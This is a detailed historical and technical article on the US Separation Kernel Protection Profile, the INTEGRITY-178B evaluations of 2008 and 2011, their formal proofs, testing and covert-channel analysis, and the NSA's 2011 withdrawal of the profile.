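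The search also covered only channels between partitions, so two programs in the same partition could signal to each other without violating this requirement. The late change to the access rule caused a further problem, because the published rule lets a vendor leave the partition-level policy inactive. Levin and colleagues state that without this policy, the covert-channel requirements as written would be vacuous, because they refer to unauthorised flows between partitions. The P2P table still exists when the policy is inactive, but subject-level entries can override it, so it no longer settles which flows are permitted.

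The profile also required independent vulnerability analysis and penetration testing by the NSA, to demonstrate that attackers with high attack potential could not violate the kernel's policies. EAL6 sets the same standard of resistance. The SKPP's version of the requirement, AVA_VLA_EXP.4, titled "Highly Resistant", was linked to the platform requirements, so the developer's analysis had to cover the hardware interfaces. Penetration testing also had to support the argument for any kernel that used software alone to shield its flow-control code from the rest of the TSF.

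Penetration testing is one of the few required activities that could expose errors in the finished code independently of the documentation. Its results depend on the testers' skill and time, however, and a failure to break in is weaker evidence than a proof. Giving this work to a US intelligence agency also tied the regime to one country. The Information Assurance Directorate announced that the United States would recognise only certificates from its own scheme as meeting the profile. Other countries did not have to accept those certificates, because mutual recognition then covered evaluations only up to EAL4.

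### What the evaluation took for granted

The profile lists five assumptions about a kernel's operating environment. Evaluators do not test them. If one is false in a particular installation, the certificate gives no assurance on that point.

Three of the assumptions concern people and premises. The site must give the machine physical protection that matches the value of its data (A.PHYSICAL). Anyone who performs a procedure on which security depends must be correspondingly trustworthy (A.TRUSTED_INDIVIDUAL). A properly trained person must assign programs to partitions in a way that suits the chosen abstraction (A.SUBJECT_ALLOCATION). Under the partition abstraction, all programs in a partition must need the same access, so the messaging program and the logger would have to be in different partitions.

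A.TRUSTED_FLOWS concerns trusted subjects. Any program with unrestricted access to several classes of data must be trustworthy in proportion to the value of all the data it can reach. A later proposal would replace the vague phrase "unrestricted access" with the ability to cause a flow outside the acyclic subset. The encryption program falls under this assumption if the designer has marked it as trusted, and the buyer then needs separate evidence that it encrypts correctly.

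A.COVERT_CHANNELS, the assumption with the widest reach, applies if the kernel has any covert storage or timing channels. Every program on the machine must then have "assurance sufficient to outweigh the risk" that it will use them to violate the policy. How much assurance a program needs depends on the data it can access. The profile repeats this requirement as an objective for the environment, which makes whoever builds and runs the system responsible for meeting it.

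In the encryption device, a covert channel from the secret partition to the network partition needs a sender and a receiver. The receiver has no legitimate access to secrets, so the assumption requires little of it. It requires more of the sender, which could be either the messaging program or the logger. Both can read confidential text and could signal it to the network partition by varying their use of a shared resource. If a channel exists, the buyer needs grounds for believing that neither program will do so.

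This assumption removes part of the protection that the separation kernel was meant to provide. Rushby argued that the software on the secret side could be large and full of bugs, because the wiring kept it away from the network. That remains true of the explicit channels, but for the covert ones the profile relies on the same software behaving well. The assumption therefore rules out the case of an attacker who wrote the messaging program or has taken control of it.

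How much this matters in practice depends on the channel's capacity and the value of the data. At one bit per second, leaking a large archive would take years, and a buyer might accept software of ordinary quality on the secret side. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four minutes. The capacity estimates in the covert-channel analysis are therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for judging whether the assumption is reasonable.

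The assumption applies only to kernels with covert channels, but the profile requires vendors only to limit the capacity of these channels, and no search can show that none has been overlooked. A cautious buyer would therefore have to treat the assumption as applying to every certified kernel, and ask who wrote each program that handles sensitive data and what evidence there is that it will not use a covert channel to leak that data.

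## The evaluations of INTEGRITY-178B, 2008 and 2011

INTEGRITY-178B, from Green Hills Software, was the first product to pass an evaluation against the Separation Kernel Protection Profile. It is a real-time operating system, which runs tasks to a predetermined schedule so that they finish before their deadlines. Its first market was aircraft, and US authorities accept the DO-178B guideline as a way to approve aircraft software. Level A of that guideline is for software whose failure would most endanger the aircraft.

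*Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel* (Richards, 2010) reports that the kernel already ran in systems approved to DO-178B Level A. Raymond Richards worked at Rockwell Collins, the avionics company that carried out the formal analysis with Green Hills. He cites a comparison which concluded that Level A lacked only a few of the requirements of EAL7, the most significant being formal analysis. That made the kernel a good candidate for a security certificate.

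The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) certified one version of INTEGRITY-178B in September 2008 and a newer one in January 2011. The laboratory of the US contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) carried out both evaluations, and the NSA did its own penetration testing.

### What the certificates cover

In NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), the target of evaluation has three parts:

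- the operating system, version IN-ICR750-0101-GH01_Rel;
- a Compact PCI card, version CPN 944-2021-021, which is a plug-in computer board;
- the PowerPC 750CXe processor on that card.

The second evaluation covered operating system version IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel on the same card and processor, according to NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011).

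The evaluated software has no file system, command shell, user logins or device drivers. A program in a partition can still operate a device if the configuration maps the device's control registers into that partition's memory. Green Hills had a procedure for adding drivers that run partly with the kernel's privileges, but the evaluated configuration contained none. That configuration used Green Hills's board support package, the layer of code that fits the kernel to a particular board. Customers may write their own, but the resulting configuration is not the one SAIC examined.

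The public certificate database sec-certs, in its entry *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, lists a July 2009 maintenance update that extended the first certificate to another build of the kernel. This build runs on a board with a different processor, the PowerPC 7448. The board is labelled JSF, the abbreviation for the Joint Strike Fighter programme that produced the F-35.

### Objects, partitions and time windows

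INTEGRITY-178B represents every resource as an object, and programs use objects only by calling the kernel. In the security target for the first evaluation, Green Hills Software (2008) lists nine types:

| Object | Purpose | When it can come into existence |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSpace | Defines a partition | Configuration only |
| Task | One thread of execution in a partition | Configuration only |
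| MemoryRegion | A block of memory | Configuration only |
| Link | Access to an object in another partition | Configuration only |
| IODevice | Input and output, and some kernel services | Configuration only |
| Connection | Messages between partitions | Configuration only |
| Activity | Asynchronous communication and task management | Configuration or run time |
| Semaphore | Synchronisation of tasks | Configuration or run time |
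| Clock | Time management | Configuration or run time |

An engineer, whom Green Hills calls the System Architect, writes a configuration file that defines the partitions, their objects and the permitted flows. A tool called Integrate combines the file with the kernel into a single image. At start-up, the kernel builds the partitions from this data before any application runs. Changing the configuration requires halting the machine and loading a new image. The profile allowed changes during operation, but Green Hills left that option out.

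Green Hills Software also chose the profile's partition abstraction, under which all tasks in a partition have identical access. This gives coarser control but avoids the weakness described in the previous section, where one wrong subject-level entry could override the partition-level rules.

The configuration fixes processor time in the same way as memory. It divides a repeating cycle, the major frame, into windows and gives each partition one or more of them. The architect can also let a group of partitions share a window. Within a window, the kernel chooses among the partition's tasks. A partition can't enlarge its memory allowance or run outside its windows, so a runaway program can't starve programs that have their own windows.

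The kernel halts any task that tries to violate the memory protection. If it detects a serious failure in itself, it stops all scheduling until the processor is reset. It tests itself at start-up and on a configured schedule, and checks its code and configuration data for corruption. The PowerPC has only two privilege modes, one for the kernel and one for applications, so only the software's structure protects the code that enforces the flow rules from the rest of the kernel.

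The static design also supports Green Hills's claim that the kernel has no covert storage channels between partitions. Programs can create Activity, Semaphore and Clock objects while running, but these objects use the partition's own memory and no other partition can share them. Partitions therefore have no common pool that a program in one could exhaust and a program in another could probe.

Timing channels remain. If the secret program makes a kernel call just before its window ends, the next partition may start late, by an amount that depends on the call and its timing. Green Hills calls this delay jitter, and a program with access to a clock could try to read a message from it. The profile required each vendor to state a maximum capacity for such channels. Green Hills gives no number in its account of how the kernel meets this requirement. The maximum depends on how the architect sets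 the schedule, the caching policy, and the controls on jitter and exceptions.

### The separation property of 2003

The formal work began with a property that David Greve and Matthew Wilding of Rockwell Collins and Mark Vanfleet of the US Department of Defense published in *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy* (2003), five years before the first certificate. They wrote the property in ACL2, a programming language with a theorem prover that checks proofs about programs written in it.

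The property treats memory as a collection of named segments. Let s[g] be the contents of segment g in machine state s, current(s) the partition whose turn it is, and next(s) the state after one step. Let segs(p) be the segments that partition p can read. Finally, dia(g), for "direct interaction allowed", is the set of segments that the policy permits to influence g. For any two states s and t and any segment g:

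```
if    current(s) = current(t)
and   s[g] = t[g]
and   s[x] = t[x]  for every x in  dia(g) ∩ segs(current(s))
then  next(s)[g] = next(t)[g]
```

Suppose two copies of the machine are about to run the same partition. Segment g has the same contents in both, and so does every segment that the running partition can read and that may influence g. Everything else may differ. After one step, g must have the same contents in both copies, which means that none of the differences affected it.

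In the encryption device, let g be the outbox, from which the network program collects encrypted messages. While the secret partition runs, it can read no segment that may influence the outbox, so the third condition holds automatically. The outbox must come out the same even if the two copies contain completely different secrets. While the encryption partition runs, the outbox may depend on the inbox, as it has to. The property does not require the message to be encrypted, because that is the encryption program's job.

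To test the property, Greve and colleagues first proved that it implies three narrower conditions proposed for separation kernels. These are that a running partition cannot change a segment that the policy protects from it, that the effect on any segment depends only on that segment and the running partition's data, and that data from outside the running partition cannot affect its memory.

They then modelled a firewall in one partition that guards another partition, b. They assumed that the firewall never puts sensitive data into its outbox, and that the outbox is the only part of b's memory that anything outside b can influence. From these assumptions and the kernel property, they proved that if b starts without sensitive data, it never receives any. MILS depends on dividing the work this way, with one proof about the kernel, one about the firewall, and a third that combines them.

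In *An Analysis of the GWV Security Policy* (2004), Jim Alves-Foss and Carol Taylor of the University of Idaho found that the published policy left important assumptions unstated. They asked Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet what counted as a step, and learned that it was a partition's whole turn on the processor, perhaps many instructions long. The property compares memory only between turns, after the kernel has saved the last partition's registers and before it loads the next one's. A program could therefore send forbidden data to a device and overwrite the evidence before its turn ended, and the system would still satisfy the property.

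Alves-Foss and Taylor's other main objection was that dia records where information comes from but not which program moves it. For example, an audit program in a separate partition might be allowed to read the encryption program's inbox to keep a log. The inbox must also be allowed to influence the outbox for encryption to work. If the model leaves out each partition's code and saved registers, the property does not stop the audit program from copying unencrypted text from the inbox to the outbox. They proved that the equivalent case was possible in the firewall example. They proposed adding the partition's identity to dia, and stressed that they saw no need for a substantial rewrite.

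The property also has no term for how long a step takes. Like Rushby's six conditions, it leaves timing channels to a separate analysis.

### A theorem for a less static kernel

Rockwell Collins had already proved the 2003 property for the AAMP7G, a microprocessor that separates partitions in hardware. Its schedule is fixed beforehand and no application can affect the scheduler. INTEGRITY-178B is more dynamic, because what happens in one step can influence what runs in the next. Richards concluded that the existing formal properties could express nothing meaningful about it, so the team used a generalised theorem called GWVr2:

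```
system(state) = system*(graph, state)
```

The left side is the kernel's ordinary step from one state to the next. On the right side, the state consists of S separate elements, and S copies of the step each compute one element of the next state. For each element, the graph lists the parts of the current state that its copy receives. If both sides agree for every state of interest, each element depends only on the parts listed for it, and the graph captures every flow of information.

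Suppose the graph lists the inbox and the encryption key as sources for the outbox, but not the secret partition's private files. If those files could influence the outbox in some state, the copy that computes the outbox without them would produce a different result there, so the equation and the proof would fail.

Under the definition, a graph in which everything may influence everything else satisfies the theorem trivially, as Richards notes. Adding unnecessary sources to a correct graph also leaves the theorem true. The proof therefore establishes that no flow is missing from the graph, but not that the listed flows are acceptable. Anyone relying on the proof has to compare the graph with the intended policy.

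### From C code to ACL2

Most of the kernel is written in C. The Common Criteria do not let a developer submit source code as the low-level design, so the team needed a second description of the kernel that evaluators could compare with the code. They wrote it in ACL2 and made it resemble the C as closely as possible. Each action in the code was meant to correspond to one in the model, and vice versa.

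ACL2 has no loops or ordinary assignments, and C depends on both. The team wrote a set of macros that let the model look like C and expand into proper ACL2. They represented the kernel's memory as nested data structures, much like folders on a disk, and a C pointer became a path to a location in them. One line from a routine that removes an item from a linked list looks like this in the two languages:

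```
C:      NextInList->prev = PrevInList;
ACL2:   ((NextInList -> prev) @= PrevInList)
```

Some constructs were harder to translate. Loops became recursive functions, and ACL2 accepts a function only with a proof that it terminates. In a few places the kernel calls a routine on the result of calling that same routine, which makes such a proof circular. The team wrote out those calls one by one, which was possible because a simple counter limits their number.

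For each function in the model, the team wrote a second function that computes the first one's graph, and then proved two lemmas. The first lemma, which Richards calls Workhorse, is that the function gives an element the same value in any two states that agree on everything the graph lists as a source for that element. The second, ClearP, is that the function changes only what the graph lists as changeable. Together the lemmas imply the GWVr2 theorem for that function. When one function calls another, the caller's graph must include all the called function's dependencies.

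The list routine's graph allows the links in the list to change and the new links to depend on the old ones. The lemmas rule out any influence from unrelated memory, but they don't require the routine to remove the right item. A version that removed the wrong one could satisfy both lemmas, though it might break an assumption elsewhere in the proof. The routine also has a precondition that the item is in the list.

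Applications can make any system calls in any order, and interrupts can arrive at any time. Both come from outside the kernel, so the team could not model them in detail. Instead, it used "oracles", functions about which it assumed almost nothing. One oracle determines how many calls or interrupts occur, and another determines the type of each. A proof that holds whatever the oracles return covers hostile applications as well as well-behaved ones, at least in the calls they can make to the kernel.

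People rather than ACL2 established that the model matched the C code. Richards describes such comparisons as typically manual and labour-intensive. The model closely resembled the code, which was meant to make the comparison convincing. If a reviewer overlooked a difference, the proof would still be valid, but it would apply to a slightly different kernel.

### The code outside the proof

The theorem covers only the part of the kernel that is the same on every machine. The team represented the hardware-dependent layer by the names and inputs of its functions and the properties that the main proof required of them. Reviewers then had to show by hand that the real code had those properties.

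For this review, NIAP supplied a list of characteristics that tend to make code correct, stable and easy to understand, such as the absence of pointer arithmetic. Reviewers checked all the C and assembly code in the layer and recorded a justification for each characteristic of each function. The review was systematic and covered a small amount of code, but it is much weaker evidence than a machine-checked proof, and the layer contains some of the most delicate code in the kernel. Saving and restoring registers is specific to each processor, so the forgotten register in the previous section's example would probably be a fault in this layer.

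The proof also starts from a secure initial state. Green Hills produced separate evidence that the start-up code reaches one.

Because the proof left out the hardware layer, it could also serve as evidence for other boards. But the proof does not support the broadest claim that Green Hills made for the formal work. In *An interview with Green Hills Software’s CTO David Kleidermacher* (Schnakenburg, 2009), Kleidermacher described that work as a mathematical analysis of every line of kernel code. By Richards's account, the hardware-dependent lines received only an informal review.

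### Testing by Green Hills, SAIC and the NSA

Green Hills automated all of its tests, derived them from the kernel's written requirements, and instrumented them to report which code and which decisions they had exercised. NIAP accepted that the tests effectively reached every instruction and every branch.

That is a demanding standard, but coverage can only measure code that exists, and a forgotten register has no instruction to reach.

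SAIC's evaluators set up one card in a chassis, connected it to a laptop, built the kernel and the tests themselves, and ran the whole suite. They read the tests' source code to confirm what it covered. Because the suite was comprehensive, they added little testing of their own, mostly of the configuration and loading tools, to see whether the tools worked as advertised and whether they might lead an architect into a mistake.

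NSA testers then installed the evaluated configuration and attacked it with the same kinds of tools SAIC had used, along with some developed in-house. They finished in August 2008 for the first version and in January 2011 for the second. Both times they concluded that the product resisted attackers with high attack potential, the top rating in the Common Criteria.

NIAP published almost no figures about the evaluations. Neither validation report gives the number of tests, the number of flaws found and fixed, the size of the NSA team or the time it spent. Their accounts of testing are nearly identical apart from the dates. SAIC's detailed findings went into a proprietary report, so outsiders know the verdicts but cannot judge how hard anyone tried to break the kernel.

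SAIC's laboratory evaluated the product against a 2008 security target that it had itself prepared for Green Hills. It also had to develop much of the evaluation method, since no standard procedures existed for many of the profile's requirements. As a check on the laboratory, NIAP's validators approved the new methods, followed the work as it went along, and convened a panel three times during each evaluation to examine the security target, the design and the tests.

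### The validators' warnings

Most of the validators' comments in 2008 concerned covert channels. They considered the kernel able to eliminate most of these and to reduce the capacity of the rest below any desired level, with some loss of performance. But the administrator's manual gave only an overview of how to do this, without the mathematics relating a setting to the remaining capacity.

A customer who needed a specific limit, such as one bit per second, would have to do further analysis. Most of the information needed was in Green Hills's covert-channel report, which customers did not normally receive. The company told NIAP that it would provide more detailed support under contract. By 2011 the validators had changed the wording, and customers were to make special arrangements with the developer.

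Buyers need a capacity figure to judge whether the profile's assumption about covert channels holds for their own programs. The certificate cannot supply one, because the figure depends on how each buyer configures the kernel.

The 2011 validators added a warning, absent from the 2008 report, about the level-two (L2) cache, which stores recently used data so that the processor needs to read from slower main memory less often. Partitions that share a cache can affect each other's speed, which makes it a possible timing channel. Partly for that reason, the evaluated configuration left the cache off, and the evaluators did not examine or test the kernel with it on. NIAP expected some customers to want to enable it for performance and cautioned that doing so could have serious security implications.

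### What changed between the two evaluations

The second evaluation used the same protection profile, laboratory, card and processor as the first. The main differences were these:

| | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel version | IN-ICR750-0101-GH01_Rel | IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel |
| Security target | Version 1.0, 30 May 2008 | Version 4.2, 31 May 2010 |
| SAIC's evaluation complete | April 2008 | September 2010 or January 2011 (the report gives both) |
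| NSA testing complete | August 2008 | January 2011 |
| Certificate issued | 1 September 2008 | 31 January 2011 |
| Other devices on the PCI bus | No security dependency | May have to be trusted |
| Partitions that control devices | No warning | May have to be trusted |
| L2 cache | Not mentioned | Off, and outside the evaluation |

The rows about devices matter most. The PCI bus connects the card to other boards in the same chassis. In 2008, NIAP stated that the card drew power from the bus but did not otherwise depend on the bus, or on anything attached to it, for security. In 2011, NIAP wrote that some of the other devices might have to be trusted because of how the PCI hardware works. A partition might also have to be trusted if the configuration gave it access to certain device registers.

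The card's version number had not changed, so the risk probably existed in 2008 too. NIAP did not explain the new wording. Direct memory access, which bypasses the memory-management unit, would account for both warnings. A hostile board could use it by itself, and a hostile program could use it through a device whose registers it controls. If that is the explanation, the first evaluation, including the NSA's penetration test, ended with a public statement that was too optimistic about the hardware.

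When it announced the second certificate, Green Hills Software (2011) emphasised other changes, namely support for ARINC 653 (a standard interface for partitioned avionics software), networking and a file system. NIAP still described a kernel without a file system. A file system or network program running in a partition is an application, and the kernel's certificate doesn't cover it.

### Time, cost and the vendor's claims

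Kleidermacher told Schnakenburg that the evaluation began in 2005, so the first certificate took about three years. Part of that time went on the profile, which was not final until mid-2007. The F-22 and F-35 fighter programmes provided the impetus, because those aircraft exchange sensitive information over networks. Kleidermacher said the biggest obstacles were political and bureaucratic.

No reliable figure for the cost is public. Kleidermacher would say only that it was "millions of dollars" and that the government had paid at least part of it. There is no published breakdown of the cost among the proof, the laboratory and the NSA's work, and no figure for the second evaluation. Kleidermacher expected later versions to be far cheaper, and estimated that the first certification had been about 99 percent of the work. The extension to the JSF board came eleven months after the first certificate,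 which fits that expectation, but its cost is not public either.

Green Hills Software (2008) announced the certificate in a press release that called INTEGRITY the only secure operating system and promised solutions "that cannot be hacked". Kleidermacher told Schnakenburg that the company was essentially saying the product had no defects. The evaluations do not support either claim. The NSA's testers found the kernel resistant to attackers of a defined strength, and NIAP offered no endorsement or warranty.

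Parts of the press release were also wrong or misleading. Green Hills Software said that EAL4+ did not require evaluators to look at source code, although the Common Criteria introduce that requirement at EAL4. The company listed a formal correspondence between design and implementation among the profile's requirements, but the profile accepted a semiformal argument for this. It also did not consistently distinguish INTEGRITY-178B from the wider INTEGRITY product family. Kleidermacher acknowledged that some customers bought the uncertified commercial version because it shared the certified kernel's technology and pedigree. Those customers did not get an evaluated product, though the shared design may have been a sensible reason to choose it.

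### The "EAL6+" label

Green Hills advertised both certificates as EAL6+, but NIAP recorded in both validation reports SAIC's finding that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level", because the profile contains so many requirements of its own. The reports confirm that the product meets the profile's requirements for high robustness.

NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) nevertheless gives the assurance level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness". This is incompatible with the description in NIAP's second validation report, which has the same date, 31 January 2011.

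Levin and colleagues, who wrote the profile, report that after the first evaluation they asked NIAP why the product had an EAL when the profile claimed none. NIAP replied in December 2008, implying that the security target could count as equivalent to an augmented EAL6 because it covered the intent of all the EAL6 requirements and some from EAL7.

The paper disputed this and questioned what criteria NIAP had used, since neither the security target nor SAIC's evaluation of it claimed an EAL. Nobody in the Common Criteria community had published a rule for converting newly written requirements into a standard level. Even if each new requirement was at least as strict as the one it replaced, somebody had to demonstrate that, and no such analysis was public.

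Kleidermacher told Schnakenburg that the government had needed to express high robustness in Common Criteria terms, and that the result was close to EAL7, with a couple of requirements left out and dozens of others added. He thought "EAL6 augmented and extended" would have been more accurate but too long.

The criticism of the EAL 6+ label was formally correct, because a developer can add a plus sign only to a level that the product meets, and according to NIAP's own reports this product meets none. The label is less misleading about the amount of scrutiny, since the profile sets no family of requirements below its EAL6 level. The correct description of both certificates is conformance to the Separation Kernel Protection Profile, version 1.03, at high robustness, with no EAL. Green Hills Software still uses the shorter label, and its *Security-Critical Overview* describes the 2008 result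 as EAL 6+.

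## Why the United States withdrew the profile in 2011

The United States withdrew the Information Assurance Directorate's profile on 1 September 2011, seven months after INTEGRITY-178B received its second certificate under it. The profile moved to the Common Criteria archive, and vendors could no longer claim conformance to it in new evaluations. It had lasted a little over four years, and only one company's kernel had met it. Levin and colleagues were still writing for its future users in December 2010.

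The NSA gave its reasons in a short public notice. Its staff had run into difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when applied to complex commodity platforms". Commodity platforms are mass-produced computers such as office workstations. The agency's information assurance director approved the withdrawal after research by its vulnerability analysts. The notice only summarizes the difficulties, and the NSA left the explanation to an email to vendors, a question-and-answer sheet and the paper "Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations". Even so, the profile's requirements and the INTEGRITY-178B evaluations show how each difficulty would arise.

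### How a change reopens the evidence

Keeping a certificate valid as the product changes, known as assurance maintenance, is hard for a separation kernel because much of the evidence describes the exact combination of software and hardware evaluated, rather than the kernel alone.

If an engineer moves the encryption device to a new processor because the old card has gone out of production, a machine-checked proof like the one for INTEGRITY-178B would still hold, since it covers only code that is the same on every machine, but much of the other evidence would not. The new processor has different registers, so the routine that saves and restores them needs new code and a new manual review. The developer has to obtain the processor's interface specifications and rerun the test suite, and the evaluators have to repeat the tests. The developer also has to recalculate the covert-channel estimates,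 which depend on how long operations take and how the caches behave. The NSA's penetration testers failed to break into the old machine, but that result may not hold for the new one.

A new driver that runs with the kernel's privileges can read every partition's memory, so it belongs to the TSF and needs the same design documents, code review and tests as the kernel. The evaluated version of INTEGRITY-178B avoided this by having no drivers. A driver inside a partition is less dangerous, unless its device has direct memory access.

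Firmware, the software that a manufacturer builds into the hardware, can undermine separation without any change to the kernel. *MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft* (Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues, 2018) reports answers from 12 people, mostly kernel developers, chip makers and certifiers. One respondent pointed out that many processors have privilege levels above the kernel's own. The kernel has to trust the software that runs there and usually can't inspect it. When a manufacturer fixes a security flaw in that software, the owner of a certified system must either install the update, which takes the machine out of its evaluated configuration, or leave a known flaw in place.

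Under a maintenance plan, an analyst could assess a change and limit the new work to the evidence it affected. Green Hills extended its first certificate to the Joint Strike Fighter board in July 2009, so maintenance could work for an embedded product with a major aircraft programme as the customer. But sec-certs lists no further entries before that certificate expired on 20 July 2012.

### From one card to a workstation

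The evaluated card had one processor, and Green Hills left its L2 cache off. A typical workstation has several processor cores that share a cache, along with a graphics processor, network adapters, disk controllers and USB ports. Many of these parts have their own firmware, and their suppliers revise them on separate schedules. Many can also access memory directly, which another respondent to Schulz and colleagues described as a way to bypass the kernel's memory protection.

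If a manufacturer offers one model with three processors, four graphics cards and three network adapters, and issues five firmware versions while it is on sale, there are 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 180 configurations. The profile let developers group parts by type and argue that a variation such as processor speed did not matter, so a laboratory would not have needed 180 evaluations. But the developer still had to obtain complete interface specifications for every type.

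In *Separation Virtual Machine Monitors*, McDermott, Montrose and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory agreed with the Information Assurance Directorate that separation kernels are stronger than any alternative, but that building them on modern commodity hardware was no longer justifiable. They blamed feature creep in the hardware. Instead, they prototyped a virtual machine monitor that borrowed ideas from separation kernels but accepted weaker separation so that it could run on ordinary machines.

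Long and expensive evaluations, like the first one of INTEGRITY-178B, made the problem worse, because a manufacturer might well have replaced a workstation model before its evaluation ended. Accrediting more commercial laboratories would not have removed the bottleneck, because the profile required NSA staff to do the penetration testing and check the covert-channel analysis.

High assurance levels remained workable for some products. In *Technical Analysis of Available Assurance Techniques*, Courrège, Barrat-Gély and Culat (2013) counted 32 evaluations worldwide at EAL6 or EAL7. Most were of smart cards, and INTEGRITY-178B was the only operating system. One of the EAL7 products, a Dutch device that lets data through in only one direction, contained no software or firmware. Smart cards and one-way devices are small, and their makers control most of the design, so neither has the workstation's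 problem of parts that change without the developer's involvement.

The NSA had been trying to solve that problem for its own users. *NSA Winds Down Secure Virtualization Platform Development* (Hoover, 2011) reports that the agency had spent six years combining commercial products from IBM, VMware and others into one workstation for everything from unclassified to top-secret work. It stopped new development in February 2011. It is unclear whether that decision influenced the withdrawal of the profile.

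### What the NSA rejected

When it withdrew the profile, the NSA ended its support for certifying operating systems, including separation kernels, as stand-alone products. From then on it would judge the argument and evidence for a whole system in its context. The agency denied at the time that the withdrawal meant separation kernels were a bad design. The trade magazine Aviation Today reported in 2020 that the NSA had still supported investment in separation kernels and least privilege as "sound design choices for security-critical systems". The agency also told developers to keep consulting the profile when they built such a kernel.

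The trouble with workstations was not the only reason for this second decision. The NSA also held that a kernel's conformance did not by itself give enough confidence that a larger system would protect national security information. The agency had shown why in January 2009, four months after the first certificate, in its guidance for engineers who build embedded systems on an evaluated separation kernel. The *IA Guidance Executive Summary* describes four scenarios. For three, the agency gave detailed advice on topics such as caches, direct memory access and the re-evaluation of components. It advised engineers to redesign the fourth, even though it used an evaluated kernel, because no reasonable guidance would have countered the threat.

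That objection applies to an aircraft computer as much as to a workstation, which may explain why the NSA withdrew the profile altogether instead of restricting it to embedded hardware, where it had worked twice.

McDermott and colleagues doubted that anyone should build separation kernels on commodity machines at all, a harsher position than a complaint about certificates. Their objection was to the hardware, so it does not weaken the case for a separation kernel on a simple processor.

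### The kernels that never finished

Wind River and LynuxWorks, two of Green Hills's competitors, had also been candidates. Aviation Today's *MILS Operating Systems Safety and Security* (2006) describes their participation in an Air Force project to get commercial operating systems evaluated.

Wind River intended to have its VxWorks MILS platform evaluated at EAL6+ and high robustness, but Courrège and colleagues report that the effort stopped in 2011. They give no reason, but the company could hardly have continued once the profile closed to new claims. Electronic Design's *Updated Security Platform Conforms With SKPP* presented the product as compliant, but no authority had certified it, so the claim described how Wind River had built it.

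LynuxWorks may never have begun an evaluation of its LynxSecure kernel. It marketed the kernel as certifiable to EAL7, but Courrège and colleagues knew of no real effort to certify it. The company, now called Lynx, describes the kernel as "designed to satisfy" military and aerospace requirements, a claim that may be true but doesn't require independent verification.

### US policy since the withdrawal

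NIAP moved to protection profiles that claim no evaluation assurance level. Each lists its own assurance requirements, chosen for a type of product. *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by Corsec, a consultancy that prepares vendors for evaluation, attributes the change partly to the cost and duration of evaluations at higher levels. NIAP wanted quick, cheap evaluations so that more vendors would take part and government buyers would have more products to choose from.

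The international body behind the Common Criteria was moving in the same direction. Courrège and colleagues report that in 2012 it proposed limiting mutual recognition to EAL2, because laboratories could interpret the standard differently above that level. Groups of vendors, laboratories and authorities would write shared profiles with detailed instructions for each type of product, and recognition might then extend to EAL4.

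NIAP now requires "exact conformance", which means a security target contains the profile's requirements, any options the profile offers, and nothing else. A vendor can't earn a better certificate by adding a formal proof. The profile also prescribes what evaluators must do for each requirement. Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for QQQQ*, a template for new profiles, sets independent testing at the lowest of the standard's three grades, whereas the separation kernel profile used the highest. In February 2025, NIAP added a rule, described in atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, that a profile must cover the main purpose for which the vendor markets the product. A company that sells a kernel on its ability to separate partitions therefore could not get it certified for its encryption alone.

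Fixed tests make results comparable and evaluations short enough to repeat, but they also make evaluations less thorough. A recent certificate in the sec-certs database, for Archon OS, covers only the two years from July 2024 to July 2026. In the encryption device, a prescribed test could confirm that the network program cannot read the secret partition's memory. Fixed tests would miss a register that the kernel fails to save, unless the profile's writers had anticipated that error.

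NIAP describes its profiles as minimum security requirements for commercial products in national security systems. For extra protection, the NSA relies on layering these products, so that a flaw in one should not expose the data by itself. It publishes approved designs for doing this under its Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) programme, which, as of 2026, policy directs owners of such systems to consider first. Products must conform to NIAP-approved profiles, and for some types the NSA's *CSfC Components List* makes certain optional requirements mandatory. Vendors pay for the testing. According to the NSA's *Commercial Solutions*, an official at the customer's organisation then accredits the finished system.

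Separation kernels still have a role under this policy as parts of larger systems. In 2018, the US government introduced stricter standards, called Raise the Bar, for systems that pass data between security levels. Green Hills Software reports that a Collins Aerospace training system for combat aircraft passed under these standards, and that the official list names INTEGRITY-178 as its operating system. The approval covers the training system, and evidence about the kernel is one part of the case for it.

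### Does an unmaintained certificate still mean anything?

In 2020, SYSGO and Green Hills argued about this in Aviation Today. Aviation regulators were considering new cybersecurity rules, so each company had a commercial interest in how people regarded the old certificates.

SYSGO's spokesman, Markus Jastroch, wrote that to his company's knowledge nobody had maintained the certificates since 2011, so any hardware or software vulnerability found since then remained in the certified products. Richard Jaenicke, a marketing director at Green Hills, conceded that this was "technically correct" for the certified version but called it irrelevant. He said that nobody had ever published a vulnerability in INTEGRITY-178 or its successor, INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, in the public CVE catalogue, and that Green Hills based newer versions on the certified code, with up-to-date evidence for each customer who needed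 the highest assurance.

Jastroch was right about the lack of maintenance, and the sec-certs record for the first certificate supports this. But he named no actual vulnerability. He also argued, correctly, that evaluators cannot account for the environment a product will run in. The NSA reasoned the same way, but this argument counts equally against SYSGO's own German certificates.

The empty CVE record is weak evidence that Green Hills's kernel is secure. The catalogue lists only publicly reported flaws, and few outside researchers can obtain a defence and avionics kernel to study. Military customers would probably report a flaw privately. A processor flaw that breaks the separation might also appear under the processor's name rather than the kernel's.

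Jaenicke's second reason is much better. Green Hills says it produces a vulnerability analysis for the specific platform and a security impact analysis for the specific customer, which address what changes when a kernel moves to a new board. But customers receive these documents privately, so outsiders have no published verdict to rely on. The documents also don't extend the old certificates to tuMP, a multicore product that neither evaluation covered.

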